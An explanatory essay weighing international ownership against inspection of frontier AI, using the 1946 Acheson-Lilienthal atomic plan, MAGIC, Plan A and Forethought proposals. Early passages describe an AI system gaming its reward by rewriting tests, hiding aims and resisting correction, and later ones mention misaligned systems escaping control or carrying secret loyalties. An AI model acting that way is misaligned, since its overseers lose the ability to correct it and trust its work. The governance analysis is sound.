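# International Ownership or Inspection of Frontier AI: Which Reduces Misalignment, and Which Only Races and Misuse?

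## What do ownership and inspection mean for frontier AI?

International ownership and inspection are two proposed ways of governing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Under international ownership, only a body answerable to several states would be allowed to build these systems, and it would own them. Under inspection, companies or states would keep building them, and outside inspectors would check that they followed agreed rules. In 1946 American planners argued that an international body should own dangerous atomic work, because inspecting national programmes would not be enough. Some people now want the same for AI, with one internationally owned developer replacing competing companies and states.

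Supporters of each arrangement want to prevent catastrophe. But AI could cause catastrophe in different ways, and an arrangement that removes one cause may leave another unchanged.

### Terms

Frontier AI systems are by definition general-purpose, so a single system can write software, answer legal questions and plan an experiment. Most proposals would not apply to programs that do one job, such as reading medical scans or spotting card fraud. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build frontier systems, and their competitors in China include Alibaba and DeepSeek.

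Compute is the hardware and processing used to train and run AI systems. In practice, the hardware is specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100, housed in very large data centres. Engineers measure the processing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training uses enormous numbers of these operations to adjust the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The weights are stored in a file, so a thief who copies it has the model and needs only enough chips to run it.

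People who want to govern AI are interested in compute because it is bulky and expensive and comes from few suppliers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that international rules would need to cover five to ten companies. It also reports that each dual-use item the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

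Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Suppose a company trains a system to write software and rewards it whenever the software passes a set of tests. The company wants working programs, but the system may learn to pass the tests by any means, including rewriting the tests. This can happen without anyone intending harm. It is a nuisance in a weak system, but the worry is that a more capable one could hide such aims and resist correction.

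Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to do harm, for instance to design a pathogen or break into a power company's network. The system may be doing exactly what its user asked. Misuse by a government is called state misuse.

A race is competition in which developers or states give up safety for speed because they fear that a rival will overtake them. In *Taking control*, a paper addressed to the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Miotti (2025) points to a small mechanism of this kind. The voluntary safety policies that companies were then proposing let a company break its own rules if the company itself judged that a competitor was creating unacceptable risks.

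### Five kinds of catastrophe

- Loss of control to a misaligned system. An AI system with unintended aims escapes human correction for good. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by a group of forecasters that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, treats this as the expected result if companies keep racing. According to ITmedia, in *Avoiding ruin from AI requires a US–China agreement* (in Japanese), the group puts the probability of human extinction from AI at 10 to 30 per cent.
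- Misuse by a state. A government turns a system that obeys it against another country or against its own people. One example is a government that trains a military AI in secret on chips it has hidden from its treaty partners.
- Misuse by non-state groups. The usual example is a biological attack. Miotti cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who predicted in 2023 that systems enabling many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks were likely within two to three years.
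- A race or war between states. Racing makes the other catastrophes likelier, and it can also end in fighting. As ITmedia summarises the argument, a state that expects a rival to dominate it has a motive to strike first, by cyberattack, by sabotage of data centres or by conventional war, before the rival can deploy superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).
- Power concentration. A small group gains control that others can no longer check or reverse. The AI Futures Project thinks this could follow even if the companies do align their systems, because a few people, or one person, might then control the world's only superintelligences for some months.

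Alignment and good government are therefore separate problems. Even if a system does what its developers intend, they can use it to establish a dictatorship. Well-intentioned developers can also build a system that escapes their control.

### International ownership: the MAGIC proposal

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed an institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.) They go beyond inspection mainly because many auditing proposals would test a system only after it is built, which they consider too late, since a system might gain dangerous abilities rapidly during training. They want constant oversight during training, with the means to abort it, and they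 conclude that this requires a monopoly in one central facility and a ban on advanced AI development by anyone else.

Signatory states would prohibit training runs that use more than a fixed amount of compute, for which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10^24 FLOP. Cloud-computing companies, whose machines almost all AI companies use, would have to block larger runs, and the signatories would verify one another's enforcement. To make the ban last, they would also track chips through a directory and restrict countries that stayed out or broke the rules from importing AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that compute is an imperfect measure. As algorithms improve, developers can get the same capability from less compute, so MAGIC would have to lower the threshold over time, and the method might eventually stop working.

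Miotti, who describes 10^24 FLOP as around the size of ChatGPT, proposes a version with three tiers. Only MAGIC may build systems above a "moratorium threshold", while anyone may build those below a lower "danger threshold". A company may build systems between the two if it first gives a regulator certified by MAGIC positive evidence that the risk is acceptably low. The ownership plan therefore includes some inspection, for systems below the frontier.

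Staff at the facility would be required to build as safely as possible, with speed secondary. They would begin with models no more capable than existing ones (GPT-4 was the reference point in 2023) and redesign them so that people can interpret how they work and their abilities have known limits. Only after proving such a model safe would they slowly extend its capabilities. If they could not prove it safe, they would stop and wait for new evidence. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that they have little empirical evidence for these safer designs. They also expect the designs to carry a "safety tax", a loss of capability or commercial appeal that would make them fail in a competitive market.

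Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme. MAGIC would keep its systems off the internet, divide its scientists into compartments, monitor their lives for signs of trouble and bind them to secrecy on pain of imprisonment. The proposal suggests a neutral site, such as Singapore. It also acknowledges that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one centralised effort. A possible compromise is a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, each with its own scientific direction, though this would weaken security somewhat.

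States would create MAGIC by treaty. The United States and China might champion it, but every other country would need a credible promise that it could join. Members would share the benefits, which would probably come first from narrow scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. General-purpose systems would follow if the staff judged them safe enough, and members would divide the economic gains equitably. The aim would be broad participation in the ban but narrow participation in the most sensitive research, so a country could join and profit without having access to that research.

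Hausenloy and colleagues say that they do not discuss whether such a ban is politically feasible or what laws and rules would enforce it, beyond suggesting that national bans in the United States and a few other countries could grow into a treaty. They do not dismiss the misuse of models below the threshold, but their proposal is not aimed at it. They offer MAGIC as one possible scenario, compatible with other institutions such as an auditing body. Other designs for an international developer exist, including one modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite consortium, but MAGIC's mandate is the most strictly exclusive.

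### What "CERN for AI" has meant

Miotti calls MAGIC a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many states fund together. The label is popular but a poor guide to what a proposal contains. In *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping*, a 2023 project for an AI governance course, Wright found some "CERN for AI" proposals vague and could not tell whether they were meant to advance safety or capabilities.

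In its most modest sense, the phrase means a shared facility for scientists. Science|Business reported that the EU's science advisers backed a plan of this type to help researchers use AI. An official of a European universities' association welcomed the plan, citing how CERN pooled resources. Chatham House, the British think tank, uses the same phrase for a coordinated international effort on safety research.

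A third meaning is industrial. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank International Centre for Future Generations, criticizes earlier plans for focusing too narrowly on science and academia. The think tank wants a European institute that can produce world-leading, trustworthy models and win Europe a market share worth trillions of euros. Its blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*, presents the institute as an answer to a call from European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) has a similar ambition without the label. It proposes that a group of "bridge powers" pool data, infrastructure and research to reach the frontier and perhaps pass it. Both projects would add a competitor to the field.

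Other uses of the phrase are closer to a monopoly. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he had long hoped for an international equivalent of CERN in which the best minds would take the final steps to AGI together. His answer, reproduced in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), describes a collaboration but does not specify who would own the result. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, wants to merge frontier AI efforts into a single project that is highly secure, safe and transparent. Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a facility that would centralise frontier training runs, and a separate agency that would monitor compute and supervise model releases.

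International ownership, as defined above, covers only the last step of this progression, in which a project that answers to several states is the only one allowed to build frontier AI. A multinational laboratory with rivals does not count, because it is one more developer and its rivals still need to be governed.

### Inspection: Plan A

*AI 2040* recommends Plan A, which takes the other route. AI Futures Project presents the plan as a year-by-year story of what governments should do, not a prediction of what they will do. In the story, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal in which the two countries jointly regulate frontier AI, so that each can take its time without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

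Under Plan A, AI companies would go on training and selling models, but with limits on where they train and how far they may go. Scott Alexander (2026), who contributed some of the writing to the plan but speaks only for himself, names Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI as examples in *Introducing Plan A*. Dozens more companies would catch up with them, helped by a rule that makes AI research public. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then find out where the existing chips are, and finally move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that each side's auditors may inspect. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* requires at least enough openness for each government to verify that the other is keeping the agreement without having to trust it.

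Within those data centres, a shared ceiling limits how capable a system may be, and both countries raise it at the same time and rate. According to ITmedia, the 2029 deal pauses the development of new models while existing ones keep running, and by 2030 most states have joined a consortium. Capabilities then rise in stages to the level of top human experts. From 2035 the ceiling stays fixed while researchers work on alignment, and from 2040 governments relax it, but only once safety has been confirmed.

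Inspectors can check several kinds of rules. The simplest concern chips or the size of a training run. A capability ceiling is harder to check because it requires evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do or tends to do. An alignment standard, which requires a developer to show that a system is not dangerously misaligned, is harder still. A developer might try to meet it with a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. In Alexander's account, the safety case for the expert-level systems of the 2030s rests mostly on keeping them inside guarded data centres, because developers may not yet be able to vouch for the systems' aims.

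The design has no single global regulator. In a discussion of the essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a commenter who writes as one of the planners calls it "relatively structureless", with governments handling matters case by case beyond transparency and deterrence. The essay gives an example from the scenario, in which a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let an AI system learn on the job from small amounts of data. Companies and nonprofits around the world notice quickly, and an urgent argument begins over whether to allow it.

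Under the plan's system of deterrence, "mutually assured compute destruction", each great power could destroy the other's data centres but would lose its own. This is meant to discourage breakout, in which a state or company leaves an agreement and quickly builds or uses forbidden systems.

### Who builds, and what they build

Ownership changes who builds frontier AI and why. A single project has no commercial rival, and several governments share control of it. But misalignment arises in training. The system that learned to rewrite its tests would learn to do the same from the same training under any owner. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this point by analogy to alchemists, who can no more turn lead into gold in an international collaboration than they can alone.

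Hausenloy and colleagues answer that a single project would not run the same training. It would have time to look for safer designs and a mandate to stop when it could not prove them safe. This claim assumes that the people in the project would behave a certain way, which depends on more than their having no competitors.

The comparison with Plan A needs care because both proposals include a limit that states enforce on everybody. Any safety gained by slowing down comes from that limit, which could also apply to inspected companies. The narrower question about ownership is whether, once states have agreed to slow down, putting one international body in charge of development makes the system more likely to do what its developers intended.

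## Why did the atomic planners of 1946 prefer ownership?

The American planners of 1946 faced a similar question about atomic energy: if states agreed to limit dangerous work, who should carry it out? That January the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity supplier. The committee consulted a group led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. In March the department published the group's plan as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), commonly known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It offered the plan as a starting point for public discussion, not as policy.

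The consultants recall in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that they were at first preoccupied with making inspection work but gave up the idea as they studied the technical facts. They decided that any adequate plan had to give warning early enough for other countries to act, cope with dangers that nobody had yet discovered, and leave a country such as the United States relatively secure if the plan collapsed.

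### The case against inspection

A nuclear reactor produces heat that can generate electricity. It also turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which can fuel another reactor or make a bomb. If a treaty let countries run reactors for power but forbade them to put the plutonium in weapons, an inspector who found a reactor operating legally would still have to guess what the government meant to do with the plutonium. The guess might also come too late, because a government that already held plutonium could load it into a prepared weapon within days or hours, according to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), a set of lecture notes from Nuclear Policy 101.

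Rivalry made the inspector's task harder still. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that as long as nations competed in this work, the ban itself would encourage them to evade it secretly, because only good faith and international policing would stop them. The report also rejects banning atomic energy altogether, because enforcing such a ban with "an army of inspectors roaming the earth" would exhaust everyone and provide no security.

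They proposed instead that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own and run everything that could be a step towards a bomb. This covered uranium mines, the plants that concentrate the explosive form of uranium, the reactors that make plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. The consultants expected control to become manageable once rival nations were out of this work. Inspectors would no longer have to establish what a mine or reactor was for, because the existence of any that the Authority did not run would be a warning.

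A country might still seize the Authority's plants on its own soil, and the consultants did not think UN guards could prevent it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among the nations, so that a seizure would give no immediate advantage. The country would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war.

The planners did not want the Authority to run everything. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warns that a total monopoly would be hard to live under and would cause, to a lesser degree, the same suspicion and deceit that the planners expected from inspection. It leaves medical isotopes, small research reactors and some power stations to nations and companies.

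### An agency that builds as well as polices

The consultants' second argument for ownership was that an agency that only policed might lack the knowledge to recognise a new way of separating uranium. In 1946 the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that separated uranium for bombs were huge and used enormous amounts of power. The consultants thought this would probably always be true of such plants, but pointed out that no law of nature ruled out a compact method. They believed good scientists would not join an agency that only policed, or would not stay.

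The planners wanted the Authority to be at the front of the field, even in atomic explosives. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says that only the best-informed agency could tell where to draw the line between dangerous and harmless work, and that it had to be the first to know when a discovery moved that line.

An owner could also design its operations to be easy to check. The Authority might leave an ore deposit in the ground because auditors could not keep track of the output, or choose one method of separating uranium over another because it was easier to control. Formal inspection would become a minor activity, systematic only for raw materials. The Authority's engineers would visit national power reactors mainly to give technical advice, and the consultants expected them to learn more that way than from any direct inspection.

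### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, but Baruch rewrote it first. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the result as more hawkish and friendlier to business. Baruch gave mining and refining to private industry. He wanted to remove the Security Council veto on atomic matters so that no great power could block the punishment of a violator, and punishments might include atomic attack. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, when the United States had given up little and could still pull out. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) notes that the United States would start destroying its bombs only once the plan was in force.

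The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, banning atomic weapons first and destroying existing ones within three months. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed even with better diplomacy. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb, and many American officials wanted to keep theirs. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to the state's survival. Ownership would not have removed this obstacle, because the Authority's geologists would have needed access to every country to search for uranium, and the consultants insisted that they have a permanent right to return. Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that this is a single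 case, and that more can be learned from the planners' reasoning than from the outcome. The failure is good evidence of how hard it is to get rivals to agree, but very weak evidence of how the Authority would have performed.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects national facilities but does not own them, which is the kind of control the consultants had rejected. Summerscales counts France, India and Pakistan among the countries that received peaceful nuclear help under the American Atoms for Peace programme and went on to build weapons. This supports the consultants' fear of leaving dangerous plants in national hands, but no one can show that the Authority they proposed would have done better, because it was never created.

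### Diversion and misalignment

The hazard in all these arguments is diversion, which means taking material from a peaceful programme to make a bomb. Diversion requires a human decision, and usually many people to carry it out. The consultants based their classification on this fact. They called an activity safe if it was physically incapable of contributing to a weapon, whatever its operators wanted, and dangerous if its safety depended on the operators' motives. They concluded that no atomic programme could consist of safe activities alone, because somebody had to make the fuel. Ownership addressed this problem by giving the dangerous work to people who had no national reason to misuse it.

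An AI system can become misaligned without anyone deciding to make it so. The staff of an international AI project could be loyal to every member state and still unknowingly train a misaligned system. Plutonium stays in its vault until someone removes it, so a trustworthy custodian solves much of the problem. Putting a misaligned AI system under the same custodian does not address the cause of the misalignment, and a capable enough system might itself work against the precautions around it.

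AI may also lack the warning period that the consultants relied on. They could count on a year or more of warning because a country that seized the plants would still have to make the bombs. A finished AI system that escaped its developers' control would not need comparable time to build anything.

### Which of the reasons carry over to AI?

The argument from rivalry applies almost unchanged to races and state misuse of AI. Two governments that each suspect the other of secretly training a military AI have the motive to cheat that the consultants described. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the problem is worse for AI than for nuclear technology because private companies do most of the development, the barriers to entry are lower, and verification is harder to carry out without disrupting industry. They add that a state gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably strike back after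 an attack, but they see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. If there is none, the temptation to leave an agreement might never fade, which strengthens the case for removing rivalry but also makes states less likely to consent to it.

Removing rivalry can reduce misalignment only indirectly, by giving developers time to look for faults and permission to fix them, but it doesn't show them how to find the faults.

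The argument from technical competence applies more directly to misalignment. Inspectors who have never trained a frontier system could miss a new way for training to go wrong, and able researchers may well prefer building systems to auditing them. But an agency can acquire competence without a monopoly. According to Summerscales, all IAEA inspectors must train at Los Alamos on measuring instruments, many of which the laboratory developed. An AI inspectorate could build competence by recruiting from developers and running its own experiments on their models.

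Expertise also offered more protection in 1946 than it does with AI, because the physicists understood which materials could explode. The Authority's researchers would have been looking for new ways a known danger could arise. Even the most expert AI developers, however, may be unable to say reliably what aims their own systems have, and an international project that employed them would have the same problem.

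Design for control is perhaps the best of the 1946 arguments for a single project. Building the interpretable systems that Hausenloy and colleagues want from MAGIC would be much like leaving the ore deposit in the ground, because an owner without competitors can accept a worse product in exchange for one it can check.

Yet the consultants did not think design for control required ownership. Nations would run power reactors under licence, and the Authority would review the plans beforehand. It might require an iron or lead structure that could not be removed, so that nobody could replace it with uranium and breed plutonium. Governments could impose design rules on AI companies in the same way, but in both cases the regulator has to know which design feature prevents the harm. The consultants knew that a reactor with no additional uranium or thorium in it would make no new bomb material, but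 nobody has identified a feature of an AI system that rules out misalignment with comparable certainty.

Zaidi and Dafoe also judge that accidents with AI are probably harder to manage than nuclear ones, because AI, unlike a bomb or a power station, is a complex system that adapts. They suggest that the risks are harder to see as well. Anyone can understand how a nuclear weapon is dangerous, while the accident risks of AI are subtle, depend on theory or sound fantastic. The planners of 1946 could point to Hiroshima, but the head of an international AI project who wanted to halt a promising system might have only an argument and ambiguous test results, both of which colleagues could reasonably dispute.

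The plan also depended on the consultants' belief that uranium was indispensable and rich deposits were few. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepts that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Uranium did prove indispensable, but by the 1950s prospectors had found so much of it that, in Summerscales's account, controlling the mines was no longer workable. Compute, the nearest equivalent to uranium in plans for AI, may likewise become a weaker bottleneck as algorithms improve.

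### The denatured fuel

The plan left some power stations in national hands because the consultants thought their fuel could be "denatured", or made useless for bombs. This meant mixing uranium-235 or plutonium with another isotope of the same element, which spoiled it as an explosive but not as reactor fuel. Isotopes of an element differ in mass but behave alike chemically, so ordinary chemistry could not separate them again. To separate them, a government would need a plant like those at Oak Ridge, though smaller, and the consultants estimated that it might take two or three years to make a small number of bombs from one reactor's fuel.

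Time magazine called denaturing the heart and soul of the plan. It could have opened about half of all atomic power to nations and companies. Otherwise, the Authority would have had to keep far more of the industry to itself, and the consultants had already said that a total monopoly might be unachievable.

The consultants were more careful than the magazine. They wrote that denatured material was unusable "by any methods we now know" and that future discoveries might change that. Twelve days after publishing the plan, the State Department (1946) issued a press release in which twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, warned that a system of control based solely on denaturing would not be safe. In some cases, they wrote, a denatured explosive would still work, though much less effectively. If separation plants already existed, it would be unwise to count on even a year's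 delay. The scientists still expected denaturing to help. They blamed the public misunderstanding on secrecy, which had kept the technical facts out of the original publication.

The idea held up reasonably well for uranium. Low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel of power stations, still cannot be used to make a bomb without further enrichment, although this is little protection where a government has an enrichment plant.

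Denaturing worked badly for plutonium. Plutonium from an ordinary power reactor contains a lot of plutonium-240, which emits stray neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early in a simple bomb. But according to Nuclear Policy 101, weapon designers had thought of ways around this, such as hollow cores, before the first atomic test in 1945, and tests in the late 1940s proved them. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium, a fact it kept secret until 1977 (Jones 2013, *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium...*).

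Even that did not settle the matter, because the Department of Energy has refused to disclose how much plutonium the device contained, on the ground that the figure would help countries seeking a bomb. The physicist Alexander DeVolpi calls the department evasive and the long concern about reactor-grade plutonium unjustified. Jones (2018), in *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons*, argues instead that mistaken faith in the material's harmlessness made it readily available to many states without nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe call denaturing a speculative technical fix that history has not borne out, and think the planners could plausibly have foreseen this. Their verdict seems fair for plutonium but too sweeping for uranium. Denaturing was supposed to let fuel circulate around the world, which required more certainty about its effectiveness than the experts had, then or later.

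An alignment standard would serve the same purpose in AI governance as denaturing did in the 1946 plan. Under Miotti's three-tier scheme, for example, a company may build a system in the middle tier if it can show that the risk is acceptably low. A laboratory can measure how much plutonium-240 a sample contains, so the only doubt about denaturing was what that amount meant for a bomb. An alignment standard has a weaker basis because the measurement is also in doubt.

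Ownership would not have protected the 1946 plan from this mistake, since the Authority was going to lease out the denatured plutonium. A single AI project would likewise need a standard for judging whether its system was safe to use, and if that standard was wrong, every member state would receive the same faulty system. The consultants trusted a well-informed Authority to keep re-examining the line between safe and dangerous. But the warning of April 1946 came from a group assembled by General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project. Only two of its twelve members had helped write the plan.

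## Would international ownership end races and state misuse?

The planners of 1946 wanted international ownership mainly to remove rivalry from dangerous work. People who doubt that it would make an AI system safer often accept that it would at least remove rivalry from AI development. There would be no race if only one developer existed, and a government that could not run the system alone could not use it against a neighbour.

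International ownership would end races and state misuse almost by definition, but a real project might not fit the definition. To fit it, every state able to build frontier AI would have to join, and none could keep a second project in secret. The strongest member would have to leave the others some real control, and the teams inside the project would have to refrain from racing one another.

### Membership, secrecy and control

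William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, sets out an unusually concrete plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and a few countries essential to chipmaking, such as the Netherlands and Japan. Members would agree to stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. China could join later but not as a founder, because MacAskill presumes the United States would refuse. He concedes that his project is less likely to include China than one led by the United Nations, and that this "could lead to racing or conflict".

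The more likely the project is to succeed, the more states outside it have to fear. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) that whoever builds AGI has to decide whose instructions it follows, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If AI systems then take over AI research and improve very quickly, the project might reach superintelligence well before anyone else. It could automate most of the economy, disarm other militaries and stop others from catching up, which would make the board something close to a world government. MacAskill and Hadshar call this speculative but think nobody can rule it out. A state outside the project that foresaw this outcome might steal the weights, take shortcuts on safety or attack the data centres.

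MacAskill would offer countries outside the project cheap access to its models, a share of its equity and a promise that it will not use AI to violate their sovereignty, provided they stop training frontier models. Those that continue would lose AI-related trade. The equity and the trade may well tempt smaller states. The promise is worth less to a great power, because nobody could enforce it in the scenario that the great power fears.

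Even if every capable state joined, international ownership would not remove the need to search for secret national projects. A commenter in the online discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project* doubts that governments would put more effort into a shared project than into a secret one, and expects spies to pass whatever the shared project learned to teams in Moscow and Washington. Ownership does make the search simpler, because any large training run outside the project breaks the rules; the planners of 1946 hoped for the same advantage with reactors. But Plan A has much the same advantage, because it would move nearly all chips into licensed data centres, and both arrangements would still require someone to find the hidden chips.

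Membership in a joint project should weaken a country's motive for a secret one. An online comment on *Intelsat as a Model for International AI Governance*, a Forethought report, credits MacAskill with the point that member countries have less reason to build frontier AI themselves. That holds only while they are satisfied with what they get, and Intelsat's history is discouraging. According to the report, the satellite consortium faced competition from domestic systems in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, and became a private company in 2001. This competition did little harm in satellites, but similar competition in AI would restart the race.

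The strongest member is a harder problem, because an international monopoly is hardly possible without the United States, which has little reason to join as an equal. In Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), MacAskill describes letting the United States "call the shots day to day" while other members influence relatively few decisions. Half of the data centres would be in the United States. To protect the other founders, he would give all their leaders access to kill switches. He would also divide the encrypted weights among the founders, if this proves technically feasible, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. The kill switches would let the smaller members stop the machines, but not make the United States run them differently.

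Rivalry between teams is the smallest of these difficulties. Under MacAskill's proposal, the project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and companies that hoped to win the next contract would have some reason to hurry. But the project's managers would set the schedule and budget for all of them, a power no government has over a foreign competitor.

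### The case against merging Western projects

Hadshar and Tom Davidson judge a narrower proposal unfavourably in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). They ask what would happen if the United States merged its AGI developers or shut down all but the leader. "Western" here means nearly the same as "American", because they see no plausible developer outside the United States and China. A single project means that only one organisation does pre-training, the first large stage of training a model, so several companies under strict regulation do not count.

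They expect a merger to reduce racing at home, though perhaps not by much. The government could restrain the companies by regulation instead, and a merger would lose some good effects of competition. Rival companies have reason to examine one another's systems, and to publish safety research to look responsible. Competing companies may also build safer products, if customers want them and can tell which are safer.

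Later events have weakened the hope about customers. In the discussion of the paper, a critic later pointed out that people kept using capable new models that lied blatantly, and admitted to having switched to them too. A participant who had defended the analysis agreed that this was evidence against it, but only weak evidence, because a government project might do no better. That participant had also become more worried about races and now thought that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

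The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A merged project could pool American chips and pull further ahead, and a longer lead would let it slow down later, when the systems become dangerous. But China might merge its own developers in response, or try to hold the Americans back, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy could also cancel out the gain from pooling chips. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would find it politically awkward to pause. On balance, Hadshar and Davidson expect the race to intensify.

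Their main objection is power concentration. With no competing project in the West, fewer people outside the project would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. Everyone else would have worse access to advanced AI, because a monopolist has less need to sell its best systems. The project would also be closer to the government, since a president can work more closely with one developer than with five. Hadshar and Davidson worry in particular about "secret loyalties", hidden biases that make a system serve a small group and could help that group carry out a coup.

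A charter could limit the project's powers and require it to share its models, but this would probably not be enough. If the project became powerful enough, it might ignore those rules, whereas a company whose power is limited by competitors cannot decide to stop having them.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that merging is probably net bad, but they insist that nobody should be confident either way. They think how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects. The paper is a rough research note, and its conclusion depends heavily on the judgements that the government can regulate racing between American companies and that the probability of catastrophe from misalignment is below 10 per cent. Someone who expects regulation to fail, or who thinks misalignment is much more likely, could accept the rest of the analysis and still favour a merger.

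One commenter made the objection more strongly, arguing that who controls the project matters only if humans keep control at all. Someone replied on the paper's behalf that even if this is true, a merger might not help, because it could make the race with China worse.

### If China joins

That reply is much weaker if China is a co-owner, because China would then have no American project to catch up with. Another reply in the discussion accepts this. Washington can regulate its own companies but cannot regulate a race between itself and Beijing in the same way, so the case for one global project is probably stronger than the case for merging American ones. However, inspection under a treaty is also an attempt to regulate that race, and the better it worked, the less of a race there would be for ownership to end.

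Chinese membership also makes power concentration worse, because it would remove the Chinese competitor that a merged Western project would still face. More governments would share control and could restrain one another, but any of them might try to take over the project.

MacAskill and Hadshar think shared control would help, because if one government in a coalition became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. But they want the coalition to consist of democracies. They count moving from a single ruler to a coalition that represents a hundred million people as an improvement of eight orders of magnitude, and extending it to all 8 billion as roughly one more. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project.

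Their count measures how many people have a voice, but the risk of a race depends on which governments are left out. One very large country outside the coalition could sustain a race by itself. MacAskill and Hadshar would be reluctant to give authoritarian states much formal power, which may protect the project from becoming a dictatorship but would probably also keep China out. This seems to be the central difficulty with their version of ownership, because the membership rule that best guards against tyranny also weakens the claim that the project would end the race.

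MacAskill's view of an international project is still more favourable than the 2024 paper's. He tentatively considers such a project the most desirable feasible way to govern the arrival of superintelligence. A monopoly would let its developers slow down, and he thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

The two analyses disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they compare international ownership with different alternatives. MacAskill argues in large part that a project run by several governments is safer than one run by the United States alone. When he compares his project with well-regulated companies, he too worries about power concentration, as well as bureaucracy and bad decisions. He published the plan as work in progress that he does not expect to continue, and he and Hadshar stress that their argument about world government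 omits many other considerations.

### Breakout, and the fear behind a race

A government that decides to leave an inspection agreement already has an AI company on its territory, with working data centres, experienced staff and model weights at the agreed ceiling. It can expel the inspectors and tell the company to train something stronger. Other countries would notice at once, but the government may be only one training run away from a forbidden system. If it prefers to cheat quietly, it can copy the weights to hidden chips. Having their own developers protects the other countries, because they can respond in kind. Plan A adds the deterrent of mutually assured compute destruction.

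Under ownership, with the project on neutral ground as the MAGIC proposal suggests, the same government has no frontier developer. It has to collect enough chips, though it will already have some because companies may still build smaller systems. It also needs staff, and might call home its citizens who work at the project. Then it must either steal the project's weights or train its own system from the strongest model the rules allow. This takes longer than giving an order to an existing company, and other states have more chances to notice. How much longer depends on how far the project's models are ahead of the permitted ones, and on how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed to catch up.

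A state that hosted the project could seize the facilities and get the chips, staff and weights at once. Under MacAskill's plan, American companies might develop the AI, with half of the computing in the United States. The United States would therefore keep most of what it would have under an inspection agreement, and the main obstacles to its leaving the project would be the divided weights and the kill switches.

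The need to stay ahead of a breakout also affects how cautious the project can be. If it advanced as slowly as MAGIC's designers want, a determined state that left the project might soon overtake it. MacAskill wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it is far enough ahead to go slowly at crucial points. He accepts that AGI would arrive sooner as a result, which means the project would reach the dangerous stage earlier. A slower project would delay that stage but would have to rely almost entirely on other states enforcing the ban.

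Ownership on neutral ground would make breakout harder, but a successful breakout would be worse. Under inspection, the other countries would still have comparable systems and people who know how to build them. Under international ownership, a state that captured the single project or secretly overtook it would face countries that had given up their own frontier developers when they joined.

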